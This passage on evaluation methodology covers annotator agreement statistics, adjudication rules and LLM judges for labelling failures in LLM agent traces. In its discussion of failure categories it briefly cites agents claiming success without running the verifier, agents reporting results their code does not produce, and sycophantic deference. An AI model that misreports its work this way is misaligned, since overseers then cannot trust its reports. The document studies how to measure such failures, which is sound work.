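In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used such blind descriptions to test a taxonomy of failed debates. In these debates, several agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 debates on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming. Of the 3,543 that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round. They chose six broad groups of failure in advance, and language models derived most of the 26 specific labels from summaries of these traces.

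Pitre and colleagues also measured how quickly a reader would find the labels. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) recommends this kind of test, which draws repeated subsamples and plots the number of categories found, because a final count does not show how the list grew. In Pitre and colleagues' data, 50 random traces contained all six groups and, on average, 81% of the specific labels. It took 200 traces to reach 92%, 500 to reach 95% and 2,000 to reach 99%. Misread tool output occurred in only 14 of the 3,211 traces, and sycophancy (an agent deferring to others instead of judging for itself) occurred in one. The curve probably makes discovery look easier than it is, because it includes only labels kept in the final taxonomy, and the model was told to discard tiny one-off labels.

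For the blind test, three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 random failed traces, and the researchers matched the descriptions to the taxonomy. A specific label fitted 93.4% of the errors, and a broad group fitted 98.1%. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers the common failures in these debates, but weaker evidence about rare ones, because common failures dominate the percentages. The traces also came from the same collection of debates as the taxonomy, and some groups, such as "reasoning / task-understanding failure", are so broad that few errors could fall outside all six groups.

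Categories can cover the errors that people notice even if those errors don't explain the failures. To test for this, Pitre and colleagues had a model list the errors in 500 debates that ran for more than one round and reached the correct answer, without being told how they ended. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones, weighted to the same mix of subjects.

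| Type of error | Correct debates with it (%) | Failed debates with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Communication | 35 | 18 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Recovery from mistakes | 37 | 94 |

Reasoning errors occur in a third of failed debates and are just as common in correct ones. Someone who read only the failed debates would miss this and might make those errors a priority. The errors may still do harm when nobody corrects them. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main difference between failed and correct debates is whether the agents recover from their mistakes. Agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of correct ones, which is 7.5 times as often and the largest ratio they report.

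That conclusion is partly true by definition, because a group that ends with the right answer has usually recovered from any earlier mistake. The labelling instructions also differed, since those for the failed debates presupposed a failure and those for the correct debates did not reveal the outcome. The researchers think this explains why communication errors seem more common in correct debates, and they interpret only large gaps.

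Another part of the same study casts doubt on some of the large gaps too. To train a warning system, the researchers paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions. A model that was not given the outcomes labelled all 304. It labelled 134 debates as showing premature consensus, where agents agree before checking the answer, and these were split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus had appeared in 20% of correct debates and 71% of failed ones. The definitions and the choice of debates differed somewhat, so the results are not directly comparable, but much of the original gap may come from the questions or the labelling. A team that compares failures with successes should use the same tasks and instructions for both and hide the outcomes from whoever assigns the labels.

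## Measuring whether annotators agree

To test whether other people can apply a codebook, a team has two annotators label the same traces separately. Raw agreement, the share of traces on which their labels match, is easy to calculate but can be high by chance. Two annotators who each applied a category to a random 5% of traces would still agree on about 90% of them, because both would usually mark the category absent.

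In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the correction that bears his name. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate *p*ₑ, multiply the two annotators' shares for each label and add up the products. This is how often they would match if each used every label as often as before but scattered the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the annotators match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that.

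### Why rare categories score lower

Suppose annotators A and B read 100 traces and answer yes or no for two categories. They disagree on five traces for each.

| | Failed check ignored | Misread source |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 3 | 48 |
| Only A says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only B says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89.6% | 50.0% |
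| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.90 |

For the rare category, A says yes to 5% of traces and B to 6%. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3% of traces, and both say no to 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6%. Perfect agreement would be only 10.4 percentage points higher, and the five disagreements remove almost half of that possible gain. For the common category, the possible gain is 50 points, and five disagreements remove a tenth of it.

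Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, and it is well documented in medical research. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the agreements were "yes". When the researchers rebalanced the same 53 agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa was 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high. If A and B had never both said yes to the same trace and had still disagreed on only five, they would have agreed on 95% of traces with a kappa of −0.02.

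Some statisticians see this as a defect and use other measures. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is 2*p*ₒ − 1 for yes-or-no labels, gives 0.90 for both categories in the table. AC1, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found to be much less sensitive to prevalence, gives 0.94 for the rare category and 0.90 for the common one. But these high values hide poor agreement on when the rare category applies. At least one annotator applied "failed check ignored" to each of eight traces, and both applied it to only three of them. That disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know how often agents ignore failed checks, even though both annotators said no on the other 92 traces.

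However, a kappa value from one pool of traces doesn't carry over to another. Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of true cases and wrongly apply the category to 2% of other traces, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be about 0.78 if half the traces belonged to the category and 0.51 if 3% did, even though their skill is the same. It is therefore best to publish the four counts along with kappa, so that readers can see where the annotators disagree.

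The prevalence effect is also a reason to calculate kappa for each category. If the team above pooled its 200 yes-or-no decisions into one table, kappa would be 0.88, which would hide the category that scored 0.52. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the same advice for a measure that adds up agreement over categories, because the total can hide a problem in one category. Shi and colleagues had a pooled kappa of 0.66 for 18 candidate categories of agent failure, but six of the 18 scored below 0.5. One of their two panels never used three of those six, which makes kappa zero for those three however often the other panel used them.

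For a single-label scheme, the team can calculate kappa per category by treating each one as a yes-or-no question: this category or any other.

### More annotators, missing labels and several categories

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three, a team can calculate it for each pair and average the results, as *AgentRx* did with 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. The separate values also show whether one annotator agrees less with the other two than they do with each other.

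Fleiss' kappa gives a single figure for any number of annotators, who need not be the same people for every trace. The agreement on a trace is the share of pairs of labels that match. If two annotators choose "misread source" and a third chooses "skipped check", one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement is 1/3. *p*ₒ is the average agreement over all traces, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's overall share of the labels. The formula for kappa stays the same, and it can still give very low values when raw agreement is high, as *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* found with three raters.

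The standard version of Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every trace. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, does not. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels of the same trace and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the traces. Any trace with at least two labels contributes. This suits a team whose annotators skipped some traces or whose budget allowed a third reader only for some of them.

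Alpha can also give partial credit when a trace can have several labels. Suppose A marks a trace as both "misread source" and "skipped check", and B marks only "misread source". A common measure of their disagreement is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels used, which is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. Alpha summarises agreement across the whole scheme, so a team that wants to know which definitions to rewrite still needs a yes-or-no kappa for each category.

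### How uncertain kappa is

Researchers often publish kappa without an interval, although most of them calculate it from a few dozen traces. Its standard error is approximately

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *n* is the number of traces. In the worked example this is 0.04 for "misread source", so the 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 0.99. For "failed check ignored" it is 0.21, and the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.93. The same 100 traces show that people can apply one definition consistently but reveal almost nothing about the other. A more exact formula, which allows for the uncertainty in *p*ₑ, narrows the second interval only to 0.15 to 0.89.

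The table gives the approximate margin on either side of a kappa of 0.8 for a yes-or-no category.

| Traces labelled twice | Half the traces in the category | 5% of the traces in the category |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±0.30 | ±0.73 |
| 30 | ±0.21 | ±0.51 |
| 50 | ±0.17 | ±0.40 |
| 100 | ±0.12 | ±0.28 |
| 300 | ±0.07 | ±0.16 |

The largest margins are rough, since a sample of 30 would contain at most one or two cases of the rare category. A team can better test the definitions of rare categories by adding traces that probably belong to them. The resulting kappa applies to the enriched sample and would be lower in the pool.

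Pooling the decisions on many categories only partly makes up for a small sample of traces, because an annotator's decisions about the same trace are not independent. For example, if three annotators judge 14 categories in 15 traces, each makes 210 decisions, but an annotator who misunderstands one trace will get several of those decisions wrong together.

### Published agreement figures

Reported kappas for failure taxonomies range from about 0.6 to 0.96, but they come from different tests. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted failures from research papers and GitHub. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted cases in which most of the LLM judges they tested misjudged whether an agent had completed a task on a phone.

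| Study | Cases | Who labelled them | What they compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, final rounds | 15 over three rounds | 3 people | 14 failure modes (MAST) | 0.88 |
| Cemri and colleagues, new systems | probably 6 | 3 people | The same modes, unchanged | 0.79 |
| *AgentRx* | 30 | 3 people | Critical failure, nine categories | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 | 2 people | Seven causes of judges' errors | 0.96 |
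| Fei and colleagues, fifth round | 50 | 3 people | 45 failure patterns | 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | 150 | 2 people | Type of failure | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues, research papers | 80 | 2 people | Type of failure | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | 1,196 | 1 person and a model | Type of failure | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues, research papers | 397 | 1 person and a model | Type of failure | 0.72 |

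Wang and colleagues report the highest agreement, but their raters had the easiest task. The raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases, which is compatible with a true kappa anywhere from about 0.78 to almost 1. They knew whether the agent had really succeeded, so they had only three or four of the seven categories to choose from in each case. Four categories apply only when judges wrongly reported a failure, and three only when they wrongly reported a success. Kappa was 0.92 among the 20 cases where judges wrongly reported a success. Wang and colleagues credit the agreement to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour, which probably helped too. Annotators in the same study found it harder to judge whether an agent had succeeded. Pairs of them agreed on an average of 88.4% of the 931 traces, which corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.77 because successes and failures were about equally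 common.

For *AgentRx*, the frequencies of the nine categories imply a chance agreement of about 18%. With 30 traces, a kappa of 0.89 between two annotators has an uncertainty interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.96. MAST's kappa of 0.79 on new systems is even less certain. Cemri and colleagues released 21 traces that people had labelled for their agreement tests, and 15 of those belong to the three rounds, which leaves only six. The fall from 0.88 to 0.79 could easily be due to chance.

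Fei and colleagues warn that their annotators agreed less on failures that require judging an agent's reasoning, such as a superficial review of its own work, than on failures that leave a trace in the files, such as code that contradicts the report. They don't publish separate kappas, so a reader can't tell how far below 0.85 agreement on the harder patterns falls.

Li and colleagues' results look the weakest, but their test was the most demanding. Their second annotator practised on separate cases, then labelled the test cases without seeing the existing labels or the model's suggestions. Besides the type of failure, the two annotators had to identify who or what was responsible, the stage of the work at which it happened and which of the agent's abilities was involved. Kappa for these ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. The interval for the type of failure on GitHub is roughly 0.57 to 0.73, which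 is low but more informative than a higher figure from 15 traces.

Li and colleagues report the agreement between a person and a model separately, as auxiliary evidence. On GitHub failures, it was higher than the agreement between two people. However, the two figures come from different sets of cases, and a language model was one of the tools that proposed candidate labels, so the first annotator and the model may not have been fully independent. The higher figure therefore does not show that the model applied the codebook better than the second annotator did.

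Some researchers claim high agreement without measuring it in this way. Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check 1,141 logged operations in 63 traces from their dataset of agent errors. The reviewers changed 5.6% of the operations from coding tasks and 5.3% of those from research tasks. But they could see the original labels, which tends to discourage changes, and most operations contained no error to disagree about. If errors were as common in this sample as in the whole dataset, where 29% of operations contain one, the number of operations changed was nearly a fifth of the number with errors.

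### What a disagreement can reveal

Two annotators can disagree because the definition is unclear, the case is hard, or one of them was careless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty, an annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary lapses such as those caused by fatigue. Fitting the model takes many labels, and distinguishing a tendency from a lapse requires the same annotator to label the same items twice. With only a few dozen disagreements, it is quicker to reread the traces.

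Suppose the team rereads the five traces on which A and B disagreed about "failed check ignored".

| Traces | What happened | Who said yes | Reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent saw a test fail, edited the code and submitted it without running the test again | B | Unclear definition |
| 1 | A second source gave a slightly different figure, possibly because of rounding | A | Hard case |
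| 1 | A long log reported a failed test on one line | A | B overlooked the line |

The three similar traces need a new codebook rule, because B could reasonably argue that the agent ignored the failure, and A could reasonably argue that it did not check the new code. More instructions would probably not help in the rounding case, so the team can keep that trace, mark it as doubtful, and report the number of such cases. The overlooked line only needs a correction.

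When annotators disagree mostly in one direction, with one applying a label more often than the other, the label's definition may be unclear. This pattern can be spotted before anyone rereads a trace. One of Shi and colleagues' panels used "calculation mismatch" as a catch-all for questions with numerical answers, and the other panel applied "rule inference error" too freely to puzzles about patterns. Careless mistakes would be more likely to go in both directions. One annotator's habits can also produce a lopsided pattern, and a third annotator using the same codebook would help to show whether the annotator or the definition is the cause.

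Some disagreement will remain however good the codebook is. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that very high agreement is unrealistic for categories that depend on interpretation. Beyond a certain point, matching the reference labels more closely may only reproduce the personal biases of the people who made them. Their examples come from education and use ordered scales, but the argument also applies to failure categories that require judging what an agent should have known.

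### Agreement after discussion

If A and B adopt B's reading of the three similar traces and correct the overlooked line, they will disagree on only one trace out of 100, and kappa for "failed check ignored" will rise from 0.52 to 0.93. Nobody has tested the new rule on traces it was not written for, so the higher kappa mainly reflects the annotators remembering what they decided.

Agreement after discussion tends to overstate the agreement new annotators would reach, even if the team measures it on new traces. The original annotators share understandings that aren't in the codebook, such as how seriously to take a warning in a log, and new annotators who have only the codebook would lack them.

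Stopping once agreement reaches a target adds a further bias. Suppose two annotators would agree on 80% of traces in the long run, and they label rounds of 20 new traces until they agree on at least 18 in a round. They have a 21% chance of reaching that target in any one round, and a 68% chance of reaching it within five rounds even if the codebook never improves. Their team would then report agreement of 90% or more.

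These concerns apply to most of the table above. Cemri and colleagues report the final rounds of a process in which annotators discussed every disagreement. Fei and colleagues report the fifth round and describe only one sample of 50 traces, so their experts had probably seen those traces before. *AgentRx* drew its 30 traces from the same three domains that shaped its categories. The researchers were right to revise. In the study by Li and colleagues, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, before they refined the definitions and the rules for borderline cases. But a kappa from the revision process measures agreement only among the people who took part in it.

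A better test uses a frozen codebook, new traces and new annotators. Xu and colleagues gave the instructions to two people who had no part in making the reference labels. Li and colleagues came close to this with their second annotator, although they practised with that person first. Some practice is reasonable if future users will get it too, but the report should state how long it lasted and what it covered.

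If a team can't afford new annotators, it should at least publish the agreement from before the discussion, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* does. Its annotators agreed completely after their discussion, but that doesn't show how hard the task is.

### Turning conflicting labels into one

Annotators will disagree on some labels even when overall agreement is high, and the adjudication rule used to settle these conflicts can change the final counts. Teams mostly use discussion, a majority vote, a senior arbiter or the union of the labels, which keeps a category if any annotator applied it.

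The table shows the effect on an invented set of 2,000 traces, of which 100 belong to a category. Each annotator recognises 80% of the true cases and wrongly applies the category to 2% of the other traces, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | True cases labelled | Other traces labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, no adjudication | 80 | 38 | 118 |
| Majority of three | 90 | 2 | 92 |
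| Two annotators and an arbiter of equal skill | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Union of three | 99 | 112 | 211 |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false labels, because two people seldom make the same mistake by chance. It works less well when annotators all misread a trace in the same way. In a single-label scheme, three annotators can also choose three different categories, so the team needs another rule for deciding those cases.

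For a yes-or-no category, an arbiter gets the same result as a majority vote, because settling a disagreement between two annotators is the same as casting a third vote. Arbitration takes much less reading, since only about 107 of the 2,000 traces need a decision. If the arbiter is more skilled than the annotators, the result will be better than the table suggests. But one person's interpretation settles every borderline case, and an arbiter who reads only the conflicts will never notice mistakes that both annotators made. Also reading a random sample of the agreed traces would catch some of these mistakes. Hiding which annotator gave which label helps keep seniority from influencing the decision.

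The union finds almost every true case but more than doubles the apparent prevalence. Shi and colleagues used this rule to produce the labels against which they checked an LLM judge. They reasoned that one annotator should be enough if that annotator can cite concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a message from the test. This makes sense when missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, and requiring evidence should lead to fewer false labels than the table shows. The union still favours inclusion, so a team should not use it to estimate how common a category is. It also doesn't suit a single-label scheme, because a trace would get two labels when annotators disagreed.

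Such a calculation doesn't cover discussion, because the annotators can change their minds. When they discuss a disagreement, one may point to evidence the other overlooked, and they often find gaps in the codebook. Wang and colleagues used discussion to settle conflicts over whether phone agents had succeeded. The risk is that the more senior or more persistent person wins, which annotators can reduce by writing down their reasons and evidence before they talk. Discussion is also slow, so it is most useful while the definitions are still changing. An arbiter is better suited to a large batch of labels under a frozen codebook.

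The team should keep the original labels whichever rule it uses. It needs them to see later which gold labels were contested and to calculate kappa, which Li and colleagues did before settling any conflicts.

### Agreement and validity

High agreement shows that people apply a definition consistently, but the definition may still be wrong. The team could have decided the other way about the three traces in which the agent edited the code after a failed test and never reran it. Under A's reading, kappa on the 100 traces would rise to 0.88, nearly as high as the 0.93 under B's, but A and B would then agree on four cases of "failed check ignored" instead of seven. The choice between the readings depends on what the team wants to repair. A rule that blocks submission after a failed test would not stop an agent that treats its latest edit as the solution, but a rule that requires a test after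 the last edit would.

Annotators can also agree perfectly on categories that are useless. Sorting failures by whether the trace has more than 50 steps would give a kappa of 1. Annotators would agree nearly as well on a category called "tool call failed", but Li and colleagues describe three different problems that can cause it: the agent invented an argument, the external service was unavailable, or the service returned a malformed response that the agent didn't check. These need different fixes, and annotators have to use judgement to tell them apart, which lowers agreement.

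Annotators can all make the same mistake. When a trace leaves out what happened inside a tool, every annotator may blame the agent because the agent's messages are all they can see. Their labels count as agreement in the kappa calculation even if the tool caused the failure. Evidence about causes has to come from elsewhere, such as reruns of the system.

A team that keeps only categories with high agreement will therefore tend to keep visible symptoms and drop failures that take more interpretation. Shi and colleagues moved the six categories with low agreement into "others" in their main results. These included stopping too early and doing too little web research, both plausible ways for an agent to fail. Low agreement was a good reason not to publish counts for these categories, but it doesn't show that the failures are rare. Fei and colleagues instead kept the patterns that depend on judgement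 and marked their rates as less certain.

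## Extending human labels to the full set with a model

If annotators read 200 of the 5,000 failures in the invented pool, 4,800 remain unlabelled. An LLM judge using the same codebook can label them, but its errors are often biased in one direction, and labelling more failures with the same judge doesn't reduce that bias. The team therefore needs human labels to write the judge's prompt, measure its errors and correct the final counts.

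### Building and testing a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the trace, the codebook's definitions and a few examples labelled by people. The judge returns the categories that apply, preferably with a quotation from the trace for each, so that people can check the labels quickly. The judge also needs the right evidence, because an agent can report a result that its own code does not produce. Fei and colleagues therefore built a judge that examines the agent's files as well as its report.

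Husain and Shankar recommend using ordinary code instead of a judge wherever an objective rule can identify the failure, such as invalid JSON or, in the invented pool, a repeated failed action.

Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each category that needs a judge and splitting them into three sets. The training set contains 10% to 20% of the examples, which may appear in the prompt. The development set contains 40% to 45%, and the team runs the judge on it, studies the judge's mistakes and revises the prompt. The test set contains the remaining 40% to 45%, and the team uses it only once, at the end. They want at least 30 traces with the failure and 30 without it in both the development and the test set, which takes about 135 examples in total.

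The test measures the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it labels, and its specificity, which is the share of other traces it leaves unlabelled. With 40 true cases in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

A balanced test set can also overstate the share of the judge's positive labels that will be right. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If half the traces in the test set have the failure, 94% of the judge's positive labels are right. If only 3% of the traces in the pool have it, 33% of the positive labels are right, because far more traces lack the failure and the judge wrongly labels 5% of those as positive.

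### MAST's judge

In an early example, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the MAST definitions and had it mark which of the 14 failure modes occurred in each trace. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised its agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77, its sensitivity from 62% to 77%, and the share of its positive labels that were correct from 68% to 83%.

The judge was 94% accurate, but a judge that always answered no would have been about 84% accurate, because the other figures imply that people answered yes in only about 16% of decisions. The test was also small, because it used held-out traces from the human agreement studies.

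The paper's introduction appears to present a kappa of 0.79 on two new systems as the judge's score, but the methods section describes that figure as agreement between people. The paper gives no separate figure for the judge on those systems.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, nevertheless cites the judge's 0.77 as a reference point. It applied the MAST categories to more than 1,600 failed traces and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 87.5% is raw agreement on one label per trace, while 0.77 is corrected for chance and covers 14 yes-or-no decisions. The 0.77 is also a score for o1 on one set of traces, which makes it weak evidence about labels on another set.

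### The Harbor-Index failure analysis

Shi and colleagues document a larger project in more detail. While building Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard agent tasks, they categorised the failures of three leading models on a wider pool of hard tasks. They worked as follows:

1. They drew a stratified sample of failed traces across benchmarks, models and harnesses. For each trace, a separate Claude Opus 4.7 agent read the task, the test output and the trace, and wrote one sentence on the root cause. One such note was "terminated declaring success without running the verifier".
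2. They clustered these notes, merged near-duplicates and wrote a definition for each candidate category.
3. Two panels of three people labelled another 182 failed traces, answering yes or no for each of 18 categories and citing evidence. The pooled kappa between the panels was 0.66.
4. They dropped the six categories on which the panels' kappa was below 0.5.
5. They took the union of the human labels as the gold label.
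6. They tuned a judge against the gold labels for 14 rounds and tried two Gemini models. The better one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a pooled kappa of 0.51.
7. They ran this judge on all 5,898 failed traces from the hard tasks. It returned usable labels for 98.4% of them, and most of the others were too long for it to read.

These counts come from the appendix that describes the method (G.2.1). The main text instead gives two annotators, 200 human-labelled traces and 6,028 traces in the full analysis. The appendix also gives two different numbers of candidate categories, first 16 and then 18.

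The judge saw all 12 remaining definitions in one prompt and could choose up to three for each trace, with a citation for each choice. Shi and colleagues also tried a separate yes-or-no prompt for each category, which took 12 times as many calls and gave worse results. They think competition for the three places made the model commit to a positive answer. This is a reason to test the common practice of building one judge per category against a single prompt before paying for the extra calls.

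Longer instructions did not always help. For "agent timeout", the original short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. A longer version, which told the judge to rank this category above others, gave a kappa of zero because the judge never chose the category. Revisions could also affect neighbouring categories. When the researchers narrowed "false success claim" while changing another definition, traces moved from it into "unverified claim". Revising one definition at a time was more reliable.

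Six of the 12 categories had a kappa below 0.5 between the judge and the gold labels, so the researchers combined them as "others". That left six of the original 18 categories with their own results. Wrong factual answers were the most common, at 23 to 27% of failures depending on the model and harness, followed by algorithmic bugs at 15 to 23%. These rates are not corrected for the judge's errors.

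The judge handled badly some categories that a team would want to know about. It applied "unverified claim", which covers agents that finish without running an available check, about a tenth as often as people did. A low count from the judge would therefore be very little evidence that this failure is rare.

### Tuning and testing on the same traces

Shi and colleagues tuned the judge on the same 182 traces they used to measure its agreement with people, so the kappa of 0.51 is probably higher than the judge would reach on new traces with the same kind of gold label. They describe the 182 traces as held out, which is true only in that they did not use them to write the categories.

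Part of the problem is picking the best of many versions. Suppose the judge was equally good in all 14 rounds and each category applied to about 10% of traces. The pooled kappa would still vary by roughly 0.03 between samples of 182 traces, and the best of 14 independent scores would be about 0.06 too high on average. The actual effect was probably smaller, because successive versions share most of their wording and were scored on the same traces. However, the researchers also rewrote definitions in response to particular mistakes on these traces, which adds a bias that can't be calculated from the published figures.

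The bias is likely to be worse for single categories, where kappa varies by about 0.12 under the same assumptions. Some of the six published categories may have passed the threshold of 0.5 partly by luck. Their average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the human panels. Shi and colleagues consider 0.61 close to human quality, but they selected those categories for their high scores on the same traces.

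Other features of the test put the judge at a disadvantage. The union rule makes the gold labels more inclusive, but the judge could choose only three categories per trace. The human kappa of 0.66 is not a clear ceiling either, because it measures one panel's agreement with the other, not with the union, and covers all 18 categories, including the six that people could not apply consistently. Labelling about 60 new traces after the last revision would have given a less precise but fairer figure. A team that splits one set of labels instead should keep all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split, or the judge's prompt may contain clues to the test cases.

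### What agreement with people leaves open

A model judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how agents solve problems with checkable answers, two people and a model labelled 42 traces with 17 error codes. Kappa was 0.47 between the people and averaged 0.54 between the model and each person. The model matched one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and the other on 84.5%, so its labels mostly follow one person's reading of the codebook. Since kappa between the people was only 0.47, improving the code definitions would make more sense than improving the judge.

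Kappa also doesn't show whether the model's counts will be too high or too low. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares one person's labels with GPT-OSS-120B's on 56 steps from eight traces. The categories describe ordinary behaviour rather than failures, but the same problem applies.

| Behaviour | Steps labelled by the person | Steps labelled by the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
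| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 0.43 |

A chart based on the model's labels would show twice as much planning as the person saw and less than half as much retrieval.

Teams that need every label to be right can have a model draft the labels for people to check. *Failure as a Process* used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft labels and collect evidence for 1,794 runs of coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps. Two people then reviewed each complete trace and decided every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the type of label. Both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement. This method still requires people to read every trace.

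### Reading a trace in parts

Many judges receive the whole trace in one prompt, which works badly when they have to say where an error occurred. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks tested an alternative on TRAIL's traces and error labels. Their system gives GPT-5.4 one logged operation at a time, such as a model call or tool call, with context from neighbouring operations where needed. GPT-5.4 rates whether the output followed instructions, the reasoning was sound and the tool call achieved its purpose. Other prompts cover the run as a whole, and a final step translates the findings into TRAIL's categories.

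The table compares this system with the same model reading each whole trace at once. The research traces come from GAIA and the coding traces from SWE-bench.

| Measure | Research, whole trace | Research, in parts | Coding, whole trace | Coding, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged operations that match a human label | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Category score (F1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
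| Operation and category both right | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |
| Traces too long to read | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

About 29% of operations in TRAIL contain an error, so a judge that flagged operations at random would score about 0.29 on the first measure. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on whole research traces and much worse on coding traces. It may have had trouble both finding the error and citing the right operation in a very long file.

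Newer models alone did not solve the problem. When Deshpande and colleagues introduced TRAIL in 2025, the best model correctly identified both the location and the category of only 11% of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.546 for location on the research traces, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.259 in the later test.

The gap in category scores is much smaller. For a team that only wants to know which errors occur in a trace, a judge that reads the whole trace may be good enough. A team that labels the critical failure has to locate it among the other errors, so it has more to gain from a judge that reads the trace in parts. If a judge skips the longest 23% of failures because they are too long, any problem that mainly affects long runs will look rarer than it is.

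Judging single operations isn't enough either. In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a video and eventually invented them. Checks of single operations found the badly formed tool calls, but only checks of the whole run caught the poor search and the wasteful repetition.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Madvil and colleagues were testing their own company's system, which uses many model calls where the comparison uses one. The first measure also doesn't penalise errors that a judge misses. And, as they point out, the human labels are inconsistent about which operation contains an error.

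### Labels from fixed rules

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but a rule may measure something other than the category it is named after. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested rules that classify wrong answers to questions about supplied documents. The rules compare the passages the model cited with the passages it needed. Two people, one of them Xia, labelled 300 failures without seeing the rules' labels, then settled their disagreements.

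| Type of failure | Assigned by rule | Final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the evidence | 74 | 81 |
| Found only part of it, or too much else | 71 | 84 |
| Found it but did not combine it | 74 | 16 |
| Had the support but gave the wrong answer | 81 | 110 |
| Unreadable output or ambiguous | 0 | 9 |

The annotators agreed on 71% of cases before discussion, with a kappa of 0.59. The rules matched the final human labels in only 51% of cases, with a kappa of 0.36. The rules attributed 74 cases to a failure to combine evidence, and at most 16 of those labels could have been right. The rules could detect that a model had cited the right passages and answered wrongly, but not whether it had failed to connect the passages or had misstated the conclusion.

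Totals can also hide errors in individual labels. The totals in the first row are close, at 74 and 81, but the rules and the people may have chosen partly different cases. Xia uses the rule-based labels only to describe broad patterns. The cases were question-answering failures, not agent traces, but an agent category with a similar definition would have the same weakness.

### Correcting a count for known errors

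If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the share of traces that the judge flagged to the true prevalence. The flagged traces are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

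Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of the invented pool. The estimated true rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.01/0.55, or about 1.8%. Of the 300 flagged traces, about 55 are true cases and the other 245 are false alarms. The judge misses another 36 true cases.

With a category this rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. The estimate would be 3.6% at a specificity of 0.96 and zero at 0.94, but a test on 200 traces without the failure measures specificity only to within about 3 percentage points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when a category is even rarer, at 0.1% of items, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

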